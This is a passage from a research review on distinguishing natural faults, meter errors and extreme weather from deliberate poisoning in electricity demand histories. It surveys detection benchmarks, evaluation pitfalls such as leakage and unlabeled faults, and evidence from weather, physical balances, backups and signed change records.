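The test used reported natural gas consumption, a stored history much like a record of electricity demand. But the earlier dissertation's list of causes contains only natural problems and ordinary mistakes. A classifier trained on such a list would label a flat run planted by an attacker "stuck meter" and treat anything unfamiliar as unknown. Adding a category for poisoning would require examples of it and an estimate of how often it happens. The formula above ignores how common each cause is, so a rare cause can score highest just because it fits the shape slightly better.

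### Line faults and intrusions on a simulated network

Research on transmission networks has gone further in comparing faults with attacks. In 2014, a team from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Mississippi State University tested several machine learning methods in *Machine Learning for Power System Disturbance and Cyber-attack Discrimination*. Operators normally judge the cause of a disturbance themselves, and the team wanted to help them when an attacker is trying to deceive them.

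Researchers still use data from the two institutions as a standard benchmark. *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Cyber Attack and Fault Discrimination* (2025) describes the simulated network, which has two generators, two transmission lines and four relays, the devices that detect faults and tell circuit breakers to open. The data cover 37 scenarios, of which 28 are attacks, eight are natural events and one is normal operation. The natural events are planned maintenance and short circuits at different points along the lines. In the attacks, an intruder sends false commands to open breakers, changes a relay's settings so that it ignores real faults, or feeds in measurements that imitate a short circuit.

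The benchmark contains 15 datasets of about 5,000 samples each. Every sample has 116 electrical measurements from phasor measurement units and 12 indicators from control and security logs, which is far more information than an hourly demand figure provides. A short circuit makes voltage sag and current surge before the breaker opens, while a false command opens the breaker without either.

The 2025 method calculates differences and ratios between pairs of measurements, because a real fault changes them in ways that follow from the physics of the network. It keeps the 300 most useful features and passes them to a large collection of randomized decision trees. Trained on 70% of the samples and tested on the rest, it was 98.44% accurate at telling attacks from everything else, and 98.22% accurate when normal operation was a separate class. Other recent methods reached 97.5% to 98.7% on the same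 data. With only the original measurements, the trees were still about 97% accurate.

The false alarm rate is less clear. In the three-class test, the method labeled 241 natural samples as attacks and 99 attacks as natural. The two-class results nearly reverse these numbers, with 105 false alarms and 232 missed attacks, possibly because the labels were mixed up. If about 30% of the roughly 22,500 test samples were natural, the false alarm rate was between 1.6% and 3.6%. The researchers examined one false alarm, in which a real fault had unusual voltage angles, and attributed the difficulty to attacks that deliberately copy real faults.

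The scores also come from simulated data without measurement noise, clock jitter or lost messages, which are among the most common natural problems in a real archive. Because the training and test samples come from the same scenarios, the 98% score measures how well the method recognizes more examples of events it has already seen.

*Cyber attacks and faults discrimination in intelligent electronic device-based energy management systems* (Amin, Hossain and colleagues, 2021) addresses a related problem, how to tell false measurements sent to a control center from natural faults. According to the 2025 paper, standard classifiers reliably separated the two on test networks and on data from New York's grid operator. The study dealt with the live estimate of the network's state, not the archived data a utility uses to train its forecasts.

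### Covert attacks and failing generators

A covert attack changes both what equipment does and what its sensors report. Aftabi, Li and Ramanan (2023), in *A Variational Autoencoder Framework for Robust, Physics-Informed Cyberattack Recognition*, simulated such attacks on a standard test network with 118 connection points, using hourly readings from 358 sensors. They built the demand at each point from real household consumption.

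Suppose a generator is scheduled to produce 100 MW and its output falls to 70 MW. If the equipment has failed, the generator's own meter shows 70. In a covert attack, an intruder orders the reduction and makes the local sensors show 100. The attacker in the simulation cannot change sensors elsewhere, so other readings on the network still reflect the missing 30 MW. The mismatch between those readings and the local sensors suggests an attack rather than a failure.

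Aftabi and colleagues use three kinds of residual. The first comes from a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs the readings, and shows whether the sensors agree with each other in the usual way. The second comes from an LSTM that predicts the next readings from recent ones, and the third from a conventional state estimate that checks the readings against the physics of the grid. A final neural network combines the residuals and assigns a label.

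The method developed by Aftabi and colleagues was at least 99.8% accurate in every test, but the only labels were normal operation and three types of attack. They also simulated equipment faults and concluded that the method can identify them. Because the scores include no fault category, they show how well the method separates attacks from normal operation, but not how often it mistakes faults for attacks.

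The choice of fault also matters. In the simulation, a fault reduces a generator's output and its meter reports the reduction correctly. A stuck meter that kept showing 100 MW while output fell to 70 MW would create the same contradiction as a covert attack. Telling a stuck meter from a covert attack is much closer to the problem a utility faces with its archived data.

In one test directly relevant to poisoned histories, Aftabi and colleagues replaced up to half of the supposedly normal training data with data from attacks. The full method remained about 99.9% accurate, while a simpler version with an ordinary autoencoder fell to 63% in the worst case. However, they trained the final network on correctly labeled attacks, using residuals from models that had learned from clean data. A utility with a poisoned archive might have neither the correct labels nor the clean data.

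### What the network experiments mean for a demand history

Four of the studies deal with the kind of consumption data that forecasters store and train on: the New England test, the dissertation by Akouemo Kengmo Kenfack, the 2016 paper by Akouemo and Povinelli, and the method of Yue and colleagues. They mainly flag anomalies, and the one that names causes was not designed to recognize poisoning. The Oak Ridge and Mississippi State data include both faults and attacks, but the events last seconds. The studies by Gillioz and colleagues and by Aftabi and colleagues fall between these two groups, using hourly readings from simulated networks.

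The 98% scores cannot simply carry over from data on a scale of seconds to hourly data, because hourly averages lose most of the evidence. Even if a fault cut an area's entire demand of 10,000 MW for a tenth of a second, the average for that hour would fall by less than 0.3 MW. The demand series would not include the voltage sag that distinguishes a real short circuit from a false command.

The categories also differ, and training on short circuits and relay settings teaches a classifier nothing about wrong meter factors, mislabeled substations or record cold. The attackers have different goals too. Opening a breaker causes an immediate disturbance, while someone poisoning an archive wants the data to look ordinary until the next model is trained on it.

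Comparing measurements that should agree is useful outside these experiments too. The 2025 method became more accurate by using differences and ratios between sensors, and Gillioz and colleagues could detect false output readings that looked plausible because they did not fit readings from other plants. A utility can make similar comparisons between neighboring areas or between demand and weather, although sensors also disagree for innocent reasons.

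To test how well a detector tells poisoning from natural anomalies in its own past data, a utility would need examples of both, with confirmed causes for the natural anomalies. It would have to simulate the poisoning itself, and a classifier trained on those examples might learn to recognize the simulation instead of real attacks.

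## How do natural anomalies distort studies of attacks and defenses?

Most experiments on poisoned grid data start from real historical data that the researchers assume is clean. The researchers alter some hours and record which ones. They then either measure how much less accurate a model's forecasts become when it is trained on the altered data, or count how many of the altered hours a detector flags.

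The weak point of these studies is the assumption that the historical data were clean, because unlabeled natural anomalies can make a good detector look bad or a harmful attack look harmless. Turowski (2022) states in a dissertation that recorded energy series usually contain anomalies. Luo and colleagues called the GEFCom2012 history "uncontaminated" in their 2022 tests, although they noted that several winners of that competition and its 2014 successor had looked for outliers and cleaned the data before forecasting.

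### Real faults scored as false alarms

Take a history of 10,000 hours that contains 50 faults nobody has labeled, and plant 100 false values in it. A detector flags 90 of the planted values and 45 of the faults. The researchers' list contains only the planted values, so they count the 45 faults as false alarms. The detector's precision, the share of its flags that are on the list, is

$$\frac{90}{90+45} \approx 67\%$$

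But all 135 flags are real anomalies that a utility would want to know about. The five faults that the detector missed don't lower its score, because the researchers count those hours as clean data.

The score also doesn't measure whether the detector can tell tampering from a fault. This detector can't, since it flags 90% of each. Its 67% precision is the share of planted values among the 150 anomalies. If the researchers had planted only ten values and the same detector had flagged nine, its precision would have been 17%.

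Suppose a second detector flags 90 of the planted values but only five of the faults, so its precision is 95%. It may have learned to recognize faults and ignore them. But perhaps it cannot detect flat lines, and most of the faults were flat lines while none of the planted values were. In that case, an attacker who planted a flat line would evade it.

Unlabeled faults also harm training. When researchers train a detector on examples labeled "clean" or "attacked", they count the 50 faults as clean, so the detector learns that a stuck meter is normal.

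Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, found this problem in a widely used record of New York taxi demand, which has daily and weekly rhythms much like those of electricity. The record's five labeled anomalies are the city marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that equally deserved a label, including Independence Day, Labor Day and a street protest. A detector that flagged only those seven would appear to have failed completely. They also concluded that the marathon label was wrong, because the odd values that day came from the end of daylight saving time.

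*PaAno* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in time series, still lists inconsistent labels as a flaw in common benchmarks, and uses a corrected collection called TSB-AD. It also drops point adjustment, a scoring convention that counts a whole run of anomalous hours as found if the detector flags any one of them. Under that convention, a detector that flags a single hour of a 72-hour flat line by chance is credited with finding all 72.

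### Errors already in the baseline

Forecasting studies usually measure an attack's damage as the increase in forecast error over the error on the original history. Faults in that history raise the original error, which can make the attack look less harmful. The squares of independent errors add, so if a model's typical error is 3% and an attack adds errors of 2%, the total is $\sqrt{3^2+2^2} \approx 3.6\%$, an increase of 0.6 percentage points. If natural faults have already raised the typical error to 5%, the same attack brings it to $\sqrt{5^2+2^2} \approx 5.4\%$, an increase of 0.4 points.

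Faults in the test year also raise the measured error, even for a perfect forecast. Suppose a meter records half of the true demand in 0.5% of the test hours. A perfect forecast is then 100% above the recorded value in those hours, which adds 0.5 percentage points to the MAPE.

An attack can appear to improve forecasts if the baseline forecasts are biased in one direction. In 2022 tests by Luo and colleagues, raising the load by an average of 50% in 5% of the hours in the training data reduced their new model's error from 5.38% to 5.24%. In another test, they changed the load in every hour by a random percentage, with an average increase of 2.5%. All five models forecast better, and the error of ordinary linear regression fell from 5.22% to 5.09%.

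The likely explanation is the same as in the New England tests, where small false increases offset forecasts that were slightly too low. The results do not show whether real growth in demand or errors in the record made the forecasts too low. Researchers can avoid the confusion by also comparing the poisoned model's forecasts directly with the original model's, which would reveal a steady shift of 2.5% even if the measured error had fallen.

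### Attacks that are too easy to recognize

Simulated attacks are often larger or more regular than natural anomalies, so a detector may learn to recognize quirks of the simulation. In one of the New England tests, every false reading was exactly 10% too high. A classifier trained on such data could do well by looking for that one increase, but it would then be of little use against an attacker who chose a different one.

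Wu and Keogh tested how easy some popular benchmarks were by trying to solve them with a single line of code, such as a rule that flags any jump above a set size. This worked for 316 of the 367 series in a collection published by Yahoo, or 86%. A complicated detector that scores well on those series may be no more useful than the one-line rule.

Grid data has the same problem. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) used a public dataset in which false data injection pushed the variability of the current readings about 11 standard deviations from normal. Their detector caught all of the roughly 63 such attacks in the test set. They attributed this perfect score to how the dataset's creators had made the attacks, and warned that the score would not carry over to stealthier ones.

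In *Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization*, Abdulin and Narimani (2026) took two precautions against testing their detector on attacks that were too easy to detect. They left two of their four attack types out of training so that the test would include unfamiliar attacks. They also plotted the attacked and healthy samples together and found them thoroughly mixed, which suggests that the attacks were not obvious outliers.

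But their healthy samples came from a simulated network with a little random noise, and the data had no separate category for broken meters or lost messages. One of their attacks replaces current readings with readings from four minutes earlier. A delayed message would have the same effect, so a detector trained to detect this attack could easily flag late data as tampering.

### Test data that leaks into training

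Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the training data, which makes a model look better than it is. It happens easily with time series because neighboring readings are similar. If researchers shuffle hourly readings before splitting them into training and test sets, the detector may train on the 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. readings and then be tested on the 6 p.m. reading from the same day.

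Abdulin and Narimani's study may have this problem. They took one month of New York load data, recorded every five minutes, and estimated the minutes in between. They planted attacks in half of the samples, then shuffled all the samples and split them into training, validation and test sets. As a result, many test samples had close neighbors in the training set. These neighbors were not exact copies, because the study added random variation to each minute, and it is unknown how much the shuffling helped the detector.

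Hoque and colleagues measured the effect of leakage on a different dataset, which pairs electrical measurements with network traffic. They divided it into 1,529 half-second windows, each containing either normal operation or one of five attacks. They scored the detectors by macro-F1, which is the average F1 score over the six categories. F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1.

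Their main detector was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It scored 0.96 when they shuffled the windows and 0.93 when they kept blocks of neighboring windows together. When they trained it only on earlier windows and tested it on later ones, repeating this from eight starting points, the score averaged 0.88 and ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. In a single test on the last quarter of the data, it scored 0.80. Most of the drop came from changes in the data over time, which shuffling had hidden, and a smaller part came from near-copies of test windows in the training set.

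The other detectors they compared also did worse on later data:

| Detector | Shuffled windows | Later windows only |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that sees five consecutive windows | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Neural network that sees one window | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The neural network that used several windows at once had the highest score with shuffling, and its score fell the most without shuffling. The first four detectors' scores on later windows differed by only 0.03, so the choice of test affected their scores more than the choice of detector did.

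Even the lower scores may be too high. The dataset's creators recorded each type of attack in a separate session, so a detector could learn to recognize the session instead of the attack. The random forest relied most on the number of data packets and their total length, both of which could reflect how busy the network was that day. Testing on later windows doesn't fix this, because those windows come from the same sessions. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat their scores on this dataset as an upper bound. An experiment on demand data would have the same flaw if all the clean examples came from one year and all the poisoned ones from the next.

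### Limits that better models did not remove

Hoque and colleagues also found attacks that no model could detect, because they left no trace in the detector's data. On recorded control traffic, a detector that used only packet headers caught 87% to 98% of attacks that disrupted the pattern of messages, but only 11% to 35% of attacks that changed the values inside the messages. On a simulated network with 14 connection points, combining message data with electrical measurements exposed clumsy changes to the values. But false measurements that fit the physics of the network set off the alarm only 6% of the time, about as often as normal operation did.

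Watching the network over time helped. One test checked for sudden changes in the estimated state of the network, and the other checked for combinations of voltages that normal changes in load rarely produce. When the attacker introduced the false data very slowly, the test for sudden changes caught 10% of the 50 attacks, and the test for unusual combinations caught all of them. On a larger simulated network with 118 points, the first test caught 14% and the second caught 48%.

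These results are about live attacks, and the study had no category for natural faults. A drifting sensor might set off the same alarms as a slow attack. For research on poisoned historical data, the study is mainly useful as evidence that looser testing inflates scores. This probably applies to demand data too, since demand also changes between seasons and years.

### Failures that the average hides

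A model can fail badly in extreme weather and still have a low average error, because extreme hours are rare. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia, 2026) reports both overall and extreme-event errors for Texas in 2024 and 2025. Its best model had a mean absolute percentage error of 1.18% overall and 2.07% in 142 extreme events. One of that model's two component models had an error of 1.72% overall and 3.48% in the extreme events.

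If each event lasted one hour, the 142 events made up 0.8% of the test period. Even a 10% error in those hours would have raised the best model's overall MAPE only from 1.18% to about 1.24%. An attack that ruined forecasts only in extreme weather would therefore hardly change overall MAPE, the figure that most studies report. Luo and colleagues listed attacks on peak periods, slowly growing errors and false weather data as topics their 2022 tests had left open.

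How researchers choose the extreme hours can also affect the results. Abubakkar and colleagues used an outlier filter that flags demand far from the median of the surrounding month. It would also flag a large recording error, and the forecast for that hour would be wrong for a reason unrelated to the weather. An attacker who altered the test data could change which hours counted as extreme.

A rule based on temperature avoids both problems as long as the temperature data are accurate. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) defines a heat wave as at least three days in a row with a high above the 95th percentile for that calendar month, and a cold snap as at least three days with a low below the 5th percentile. These events made up 6.2% to 9.8% of the test hours on five grids. Because the rule compares each day only with others in the same month, a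 mild week in January can count as a heat wave, so a study of peak demand would also need an absolute temperature limit.

Hours of extreme weather are not always much harder to forecast. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) found that in California the average error, measured in megawatts, was only 3.4% higher than usual when the temperature exceeded 30°C (86°F). That threshold covers many ordinary summer afternoons, so the result may not hold for record heat. Still, it is a reason to measure the difference on each grid instead of assuming it is large.

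### The case for synthetic attacks

Researchers simulate attacks mainly because they have almost no real ones to study. Abdulin and Narimani state that datasets of real false data injection attacks are not public because of security and confidentiality concerns. *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) gives the same explanation and uses the same month of New York load data.

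Simulated attacks also have advantages over real ones. Researchers know exactly which values they changed, and they can vary the size of an attack while keeping everything else the same. They can also repeat it with different randomly chosen hours, as Luo and colleagues did. Other teams can run the same attack against a new defense. Even if utilities released a few real cases, they would be poor substitutes because the next attacker might do something different.

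This is a good reason to use synthetic attacks, but not to leave out natural faults. Real faults are plentiful, and public demand data already contains thousands of suspicious hours, but it lacks a confirmed cause for each one. Finding the causes is slow, but a utility can do it without waiting for an attack.

Wu and Keogh used both real and synthetic anomalies in their benchmark, which they built to replace the flawed ones. In some cases they confirmed a subtle anomaly with a separate record. For example, they counted an odd pulse reading as an anomaly because a heart trace taken at the same time showed an abnormal beat. In other cases they inserted a plausible anomaly into clean data, such as one step from a patient's weak left foot in a record of the right foot. That step was subtle, but nine out of ten volunteers could find it by careful inspection.

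### Transplanting real faults

Catalyst Cooperative uses a similar idea to test how well it fills gaps in US demand data. It picks 30 "bad" months at random from those that needed many replacements, and pairs each with a random "good" month that needed none. It then deletes values from the good month in the same pattern as the bad month, estimates them from the remaining data and compares the estimates with the deleted values.

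The average error is consistently 2–3% for balancing authorities, about 1% for their subregions and 3–4% for the planning areas in an older federal collection. The gaps in the test follow real patterns, so they include long outages and difficult clusters of missing hours that deleting hours at random would miss.

The method counts a month as good if the screening rules flagged nothing in it, so a good month may still contain errors that the rules can't detect. Storms may also have caused some of the bad months, and moving the gaps from those months into calmer ones would make the missing values easier to estimate.

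An experiment on poisoning could copy real faults into data from other years. Suppose a meter stuck at 3 p.m. on a January weekday and repeated the same value for six hours. The researchers would freeze the readings at the same time in a January with no known faults from another year. In a second copy of that month, they would plant an attack that also lasted six hours and changed recorded demand by the same average amount. The weather, season and location would be identical in the two copies, so a detector would have to rely on the anomaly to tell them apart. To avoid leakage, the researchers would train the detector on earlier years and keep every copy of a test month out of training.

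A third copy could contain an attack identical to the fault. No detector should be able to tell the attack from the fault, so a score better than chance would mean that information about the labels had leaked into the data.

Matching attacks to faults this closely makes the test deliberately hard, and some real attackers would be less careful. A good study would therefore also test attacks chosen for the damage they do and report those results separately.

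### Scoring each cause separately

The detector in the 10,000-hour example flagged 90 planted values and 45 faults. Suppose the researchers now have labels for the faults, and the detector must say whether each anomaly is poisoning or natural:

| True cause | Called poisoning | Called natural | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 planted values | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 50 natural faults | 10 | 35 | 5 |
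| 9,850 normal hours | 0 | 0 | 9,850 |

In these made-up results, the detector finds 90% of both kinds of anomaly, and labels 60% of the planted values and 20% of the faults as poisoning. In this test, 60 of its 70 poisoning labels are correct, or 86%. A utility can use the separate rates to calculate that share for a more realistic mix. With one poisoned value for every 50 faults, only about 6% of the poisoning labels would be correct.

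Researchers should report detection results for correctly recorded heat waves and cold snaps in a separate row, because a detector could do well on broken meters and still flag every record peak as an attack. They should also report forecast errors for those days separately, before and after any defense removes or replaces values.

The test needs enough confirmed faults to measure a low rate of false accusations. If a detector makes no false accusations in 50 independent faults, a standard rule, three divided by the number of cases, puts the highest plausible true rate at about 6%. To show that a detector meets the 0.9% limit from the earlier example with 90 poisoned hours, the test would need about 330 confirmed faults with no false accusations. An average US balancing authority would need many years to collect that many, so several utilities would probably have to pool their records.

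## What evidence from outside the data series can establish the cause?

A utility can often learn more about an odd value from other instruments, computer logs and people's records from the time than from the demand series itself. These sources avoid the limit on tests of the series alone, provided the intruder could not alter them too. But a record helps only if the suspected causes would have left different traces in it. For example, thermometer readings can distinguish a cold snap from a broken meter, but not a broken meter from a forged reading, because neither of the last two depends on the weather.

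### Weather records

Cold air usually covers a wide region, so a utility can check a reading of 0°F against other stations nearby. It can also use a reanalysis, which combines old observations with a weather model to estimate past conditions at regularly spaced points. ERA5, a widely used European reanalysis, gives hourly temperatures at points about 19 miles apart. That is too coarse to show a single frosty valley, and the reanalysis may include the suspect station's own readings.

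If all these sources agree that the evening was mild, cold weather did not cause the spike in demand. If they show that it was very cold, the spike is plausible but could still be false, because an intruder who wanted to spoil forecasts for cold evenings would alter the data for those evenings.

Demand can also expose bad temperature readings. Sobhani, Hong and Martin (2020), in *Temperature anomaly detection for electric load forecasting*, observed that many forecasters trust purchased weather data completely, and proposed checking it against the power company's own load data. An earlier master's thesis describes the method in detail. Sobhani (2017), in *A Load-Based Temperature Prediction Model for Anomaly Detection*, reversed the usual regression:

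1. The model predicts each hour's temperature from the calendar, the demand in that hour and the demand in the three hours before and after it.
2. High demand can mean either cold or heat, so the model has one equation for months and hours that are usually cool and another for those that are usually warm.
3. The method flags a temperature if its distance from the prediction exceeds the average distance by more than one standard deviation.

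On data from a 2014 forecasting competition, the predictions were off by 2.4°F on average. To test the flagging rule, Sobhani altered some of the temperatures. When 10% of them were 5% too high, the method missed about 80% of the false readings, which is unsurprising because a 5% error at 40°F is only 2°F, less than the average prediction error. When the same share were 40% too high, it missed only 4%.

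The results were less clear on real New England data, where the method's temperature predictions were off by an average of 4.0°F to 7.1°F, depending on the pair of load zone and weather station. The method flagged between 3% and 9% of the temperatures, including some that stayed flat for hours. Removing the flagged readings improved the load forecast for only 32 of the 56 pairs, so many of those readings may have been correct.

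The method assumes that the demand data is right. If an intruder had raised the recorded demand on a mild evening, the method would predict a low temperature and flag the station's correct reading. Comparing the station's reading with demand in several load zones can help avoid this error. In a later dissertation, Sobhani tested a strict version, which flags a temperature only if every zone's demand contradicts it, and a loose version, which flags it if any zone's demand does. An investigator can use the same comparison to check the demand data. If one zone's demand implies 5°F, but the station reads 35°F and demand in five neighboring zones also implies 35°F, the error is probably in that one zone's demand data.

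### Physical balances

An area's demand equals its generation minus its net exports, so if recorded demand jumps by 600 MW while generation and net exports stay the same, customers did not use the extra 600 MW. This check rules out both a cold snap and hijacked appliances, because either would increase actual consumption.

The check is weaker when an area calculates its demand from those same figures, because a bad interchange figure then makes the demand figure wrong but the two sides still balance. Data from neighboring areas can help, because those areas measure the same tie lines from the other end. If one area records zero exports while its neighbors record 3,000 MW arriving from it, the zero is false, whether the feed failed or somebody blocked it.

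Utilities can make a similar comparison on a feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a neighborhood. Suppose the feeder's meter reads 6.5 MW and the customers' meters add up to 4.8 MW. If the wires normally lose 4% of the power, the feeder should read about 5.0 MW, which leaves 1.5 MW unexplained. The feeder's meter could be wrong, some customers' readings could be missing, or somebody could be stealing electricity. The map of which customers the feeder serves could also be wrong. Map errors were the main cause of such mismatches in the Dutch substation data.

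### When false data obeys the equations

Control rooms also check whether each snapshot of measurements $z$ from the transmission network fits the power flow equations. The standard test finds the voltages $v$ that explain the snapshot best, then adds up the remaining mismatches:

$$r(z) = \min_v\,(z-h(v))^{\top} R^{-1} (z-h(v))$$

As before, $h(v)$ stands for the measurements that the voltages should produce. $R$ contains each meter's normal noise, so a mismatch counts for more at a precise meter than at a noisy one. Operators investigate when $r(z)$ exceeds a threshold, which they typically set so that 5% of good snapshots fail.

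In February 2026, Xiao and Weng showed in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that this test can hardly tell false measurements from good ones when the false ones fit the equations. On simulated networks with 14 to 200 connection points, they generated such measurements from past data and the general form of the equations, without the detailed network model that earlier attacks often needed. The false snapshots passed the standard test 97.0% of the time when the changes were smallest and 92.4% when they were 30 times as large, compared with about 95% for good snapshots. A detector that had learned the normal pattern from data did worse, passing between 94.6% and 98.4% of the false snapshots.

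The attack became easier to detect as the attacker controlled fewer meters. The pass rate fell slowly at first, then sharply once there were too few to keep the snapshot consistent. Meters that send their readings over a separate, well-protected link could therefore make the test more useful. Xiao and Weng conclude that grids need other defenses alongside consistency checks.

### Adding the grid's own past

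The Bayesian method that Li and colleagues published in 2025 adds one such defense. It first estimates the state of the network from the current snapshot alone, then repeats the estimate with a penalty for voltages that differ from their usual values:

$$\min_{v,n}\; \|Wn\|_1 + 0.1\,(v-\mu)^{\top}\Delta^{-1}(v-\mu)$$

The vector $n$ contains the corrections that would make the measurements satisfy the circuit equations, and $W$ weights them. The first term adds up their absolute sizes, so the method tends to make large corrections to a few measurements rather than small corrections to many. The second term penalizes voltages far from their historical center $\mu$, and $\Delta$ sets how much variation is normal. The method calculates $\mu$ and $\Delta$ by giving more weight to times when the network had a similar layout, and it uses medians so that a few bad records have little effect.

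Li and colleagues tested it on simulated networks with large random errors at two measurement points, wrong statuses for two random lines, and coordinated false data that made demand appear 20% lower. The snapshot estimate located the random errors and the wrong line statuses but missed the coordinated attack. Adding history exposed the attack and cut the resulting estimation error by more than 70%. On a network with 2,383 connection points, each time step took less than a minute on a laptop.

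Adding history made the estimates slightly less accurate when there was no attack, so Li and colleagues recommend using the historical version only when it detects large anomalies. Comparing the two versions also gives a clue about the cause. An error that appears in the snapshot estimate is probably random, while one that appears only after adding history looks coordinated.

That clue has a serious weakness, because a real change in demand can look coordinated too. When 1,500 MW of data centers left the grid in Virginia in 2024, the measurements would have fit the equations but differed sharply from past measurements. The method could have treated the drop as false data and "corrected" it toward normal demand. To tell a real drop from false data, an operator would need to ask the data centers or check their switching records.

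### Outage, crew and equipment records

Many household meters store enough energy to send one last message when their power fails. If 900 of the 1,000 meters on a feeder send that message at 2:14 a.m. and the feeder's load drops to zero in the same minute, the outage was almost certainly real. To fake it, an intruder would have had to forge 900 messages as well as delete demand from an archive. A lack of messages is much weaker evidence that there was no outage, because in a large outage the equipment that relays them may lose power too.

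Outage tickets list when customers lost and regained service. Crew records add what the workers found, such as a fallen tree or a burned-out transformer. People often enter these details hours later, so the times may be approximate. Sobhani compared switching logs with meter data and found that some entries were missing or wrong.

A work order can establish the cause of a change that the data series alone can't explain, such as a 20% jump in a substation's readings on March 1. If a crew replaced the equipment that feeds the meter that morning, a wrong meter factor is by far the most likely explanation. A technician can confirm this by connecting a reference meter, because the factor will still be wrong. If the meter now reads correctly and nobody has repaired it, the error probably arose between the meter and the archive.

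Equipment logs can record restarts, low batteries, failed self-tests and changed settings. But an empty log doesn't rule out a fault, because devices miss many of their own failures. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short circuit in a solar array in weak sunlight, when the current may be too small to trip the protection. A utility that treated every unexplained error as an attack would misclassify faults like this.

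### Comparing copies of the same reading

Ahsan and colleagues compare the copies of a reading found at the device, in the network message, and in the log of the program that receives it. They also check whether the value is normal for that equipment, then follow it through the program's calculations to see whether anything changes unexpectedly.

In one of five case studies, the device measured about 1,157,000, but the other two copies of the reading were about 1,430,000, 24% higher. The value had changed in transit, which indicated that someone had injected false data. In another case, all three copies showed the same abnormal value, which pointed to an equipment fault. In a third, all three copies were normal but a later step in the program used a wrong number, which indicated that an attacker had altered the program's memory.

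In the fifth case, a real fault produced an abnormal reading, and an attacker then lowered the value in the network message by about 4%. Because the copies no longer matched, the method attributed the whole incident to false data injection and missed the fault. The method would also misclassify an attack as a fault if an intruder changed the value inside the device before it sent anything, because all three copies would then match. Five cases are too few to establish an error rate.

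The most useful way to check a stored history is often to compare today's archive with an old backup. If a value differs between them, something changed it after the utility stored it, which rules out the weather and the original meter as the cause. The change may still be innocent, because balancing authorities revise their figures overnight and analysts correct mistakes. If the backup contains the same odd value, nobody has altered it since the backup was made, but it may have been false from the start.

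### Signatures and change records

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners abroad, sets out how to make such comparisons reliable. It recommends that organizations compute a cryptographic hash of their data, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one value. The original data should carry a digital signature, and whoever revises it should sign the new version. A separate ledger should list every change and let people add entries but not edit or delete them. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the organization should stop the training and audit the data.

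For a grid history, this would mean keeping both the first filing of an hour's demand and the next day's revision, each with a signature and a reason. An unsigned change would then stand out among thousands of legitimate ones. Signatures cannot show that a reading was accurate when the meter took it, since a miscalibrated meter would sign its false readings too. They also don't help with older, unsigned data, which is most of what a utility would train on today.

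The NSA also advises against storing suspicious data in the training database. A utility should still keep the original data elsewhere so that investigators can compare it with other copies. It should also keep access logs, which organizations often delete after a few months even though the training data covers years.

The speed of a change is much weaker evidence of its cause than a record of who made it. The guidance also describes gradual changes as more likely to be natural drift and abrupt, dramatic ones as more likely to come from an attacker. This is poor advice for power grids. A wrong meter factor, a load transfer and a data center switching to backup power all cause abrupt changes, while an intruder can raise readings by 0.5% a month. One of NSA's own examples of drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometers, would also be abrupt.

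### Storms and intruders with wide access

Combining several kinds of records generally improves detection. In *Multi-Source Multi-Domain Data Fusion for Cyberattack Detection in Power Systems*, Sahu, Mao and colleagues (2021) attacked a simulated grid connected to realistic communication equipment and found that detectors were more accurate when they used network, security and electrical data together. They explain that an intruder may spend months exploring a network while the electrical readings stay normal. Once the tampering starts, the network traffic may look normal instead. The records are hard to line up, though, because network logs are precise to the millisecond and household meters may report only once an hour.

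The records are also less independent than they seem. An ice storm can cut off a weather station, a communication tower and a thousand meters on the same night, and leave the crews too busy to write tickets. Suppose an analyst decides that each missing record triples the odds of tampering relative to an accident. Three missing records would then multiply the odds by 27. But if one storm explains all three gaps, they may not be evidence of tampering.

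An intruder who controlled the demand archive, its backup and its access log could falsify all three so that they agree. In the attacks that Sahu and colleagues staged, the intruder started from one device inside a substation and went on to falsify both measurements and commands. The best evidence therefore comes from records kept by different organizations, such as a neighboring area's tie-line readings, or from backups that nobody can change over the network.

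### Working through a winter spike

Suppose an analyst preparing training data finds a value of 2,600 MW for 6 p.m. on a January weekday, in a zone that normally uses about 2,000 MW at that hour. The demand could be real, the value could be wrong by accident, or someone could have tampered with it. If 5,000 out of 10,000 spikes like this are real, 4,990 are accidental errors and 10 are tampering, the odds of tampering start at 1 to 999.

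For each new finding, the analyst multiplies the number of cases under each explanation by the probability of that finding if the explanation were true. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration, and each is conditional on the earlier findings.

| Finding | If demand was real | If the error was accidental | If someone tampered | Odds of tampering afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
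| The evening was mild across the region | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 to 1,023 |
| Generation and imports add up to only 2,000 MW | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 to 200 |
| No outage, repair or equipment fault on record | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 to 67 |
| A backup from the next morning shows 2,000 MW | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1 to 3.7 |
| An account with no work order raised this and 40 other January evenings | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 13.5 to 1 |

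The weather check reduces the cases of real demand from 5,000 to 100 but barely changes the odds of tampering. Accidental errors can happen on any evening, while an intruder would be more likely to choose a cold evening.

The zone generated 1,500 MW and imported 500 MW, and its neighbors' records confirm the imports. An accident in the generation or import feed would usually have changed the total as well. Software might still have calculated demand from a bad figure that somebody later corrected, so an accident remains much more likely than tampering. No outage or fault was recorded, which makes an accident somewhat less likely, but many accidents are never recorded.

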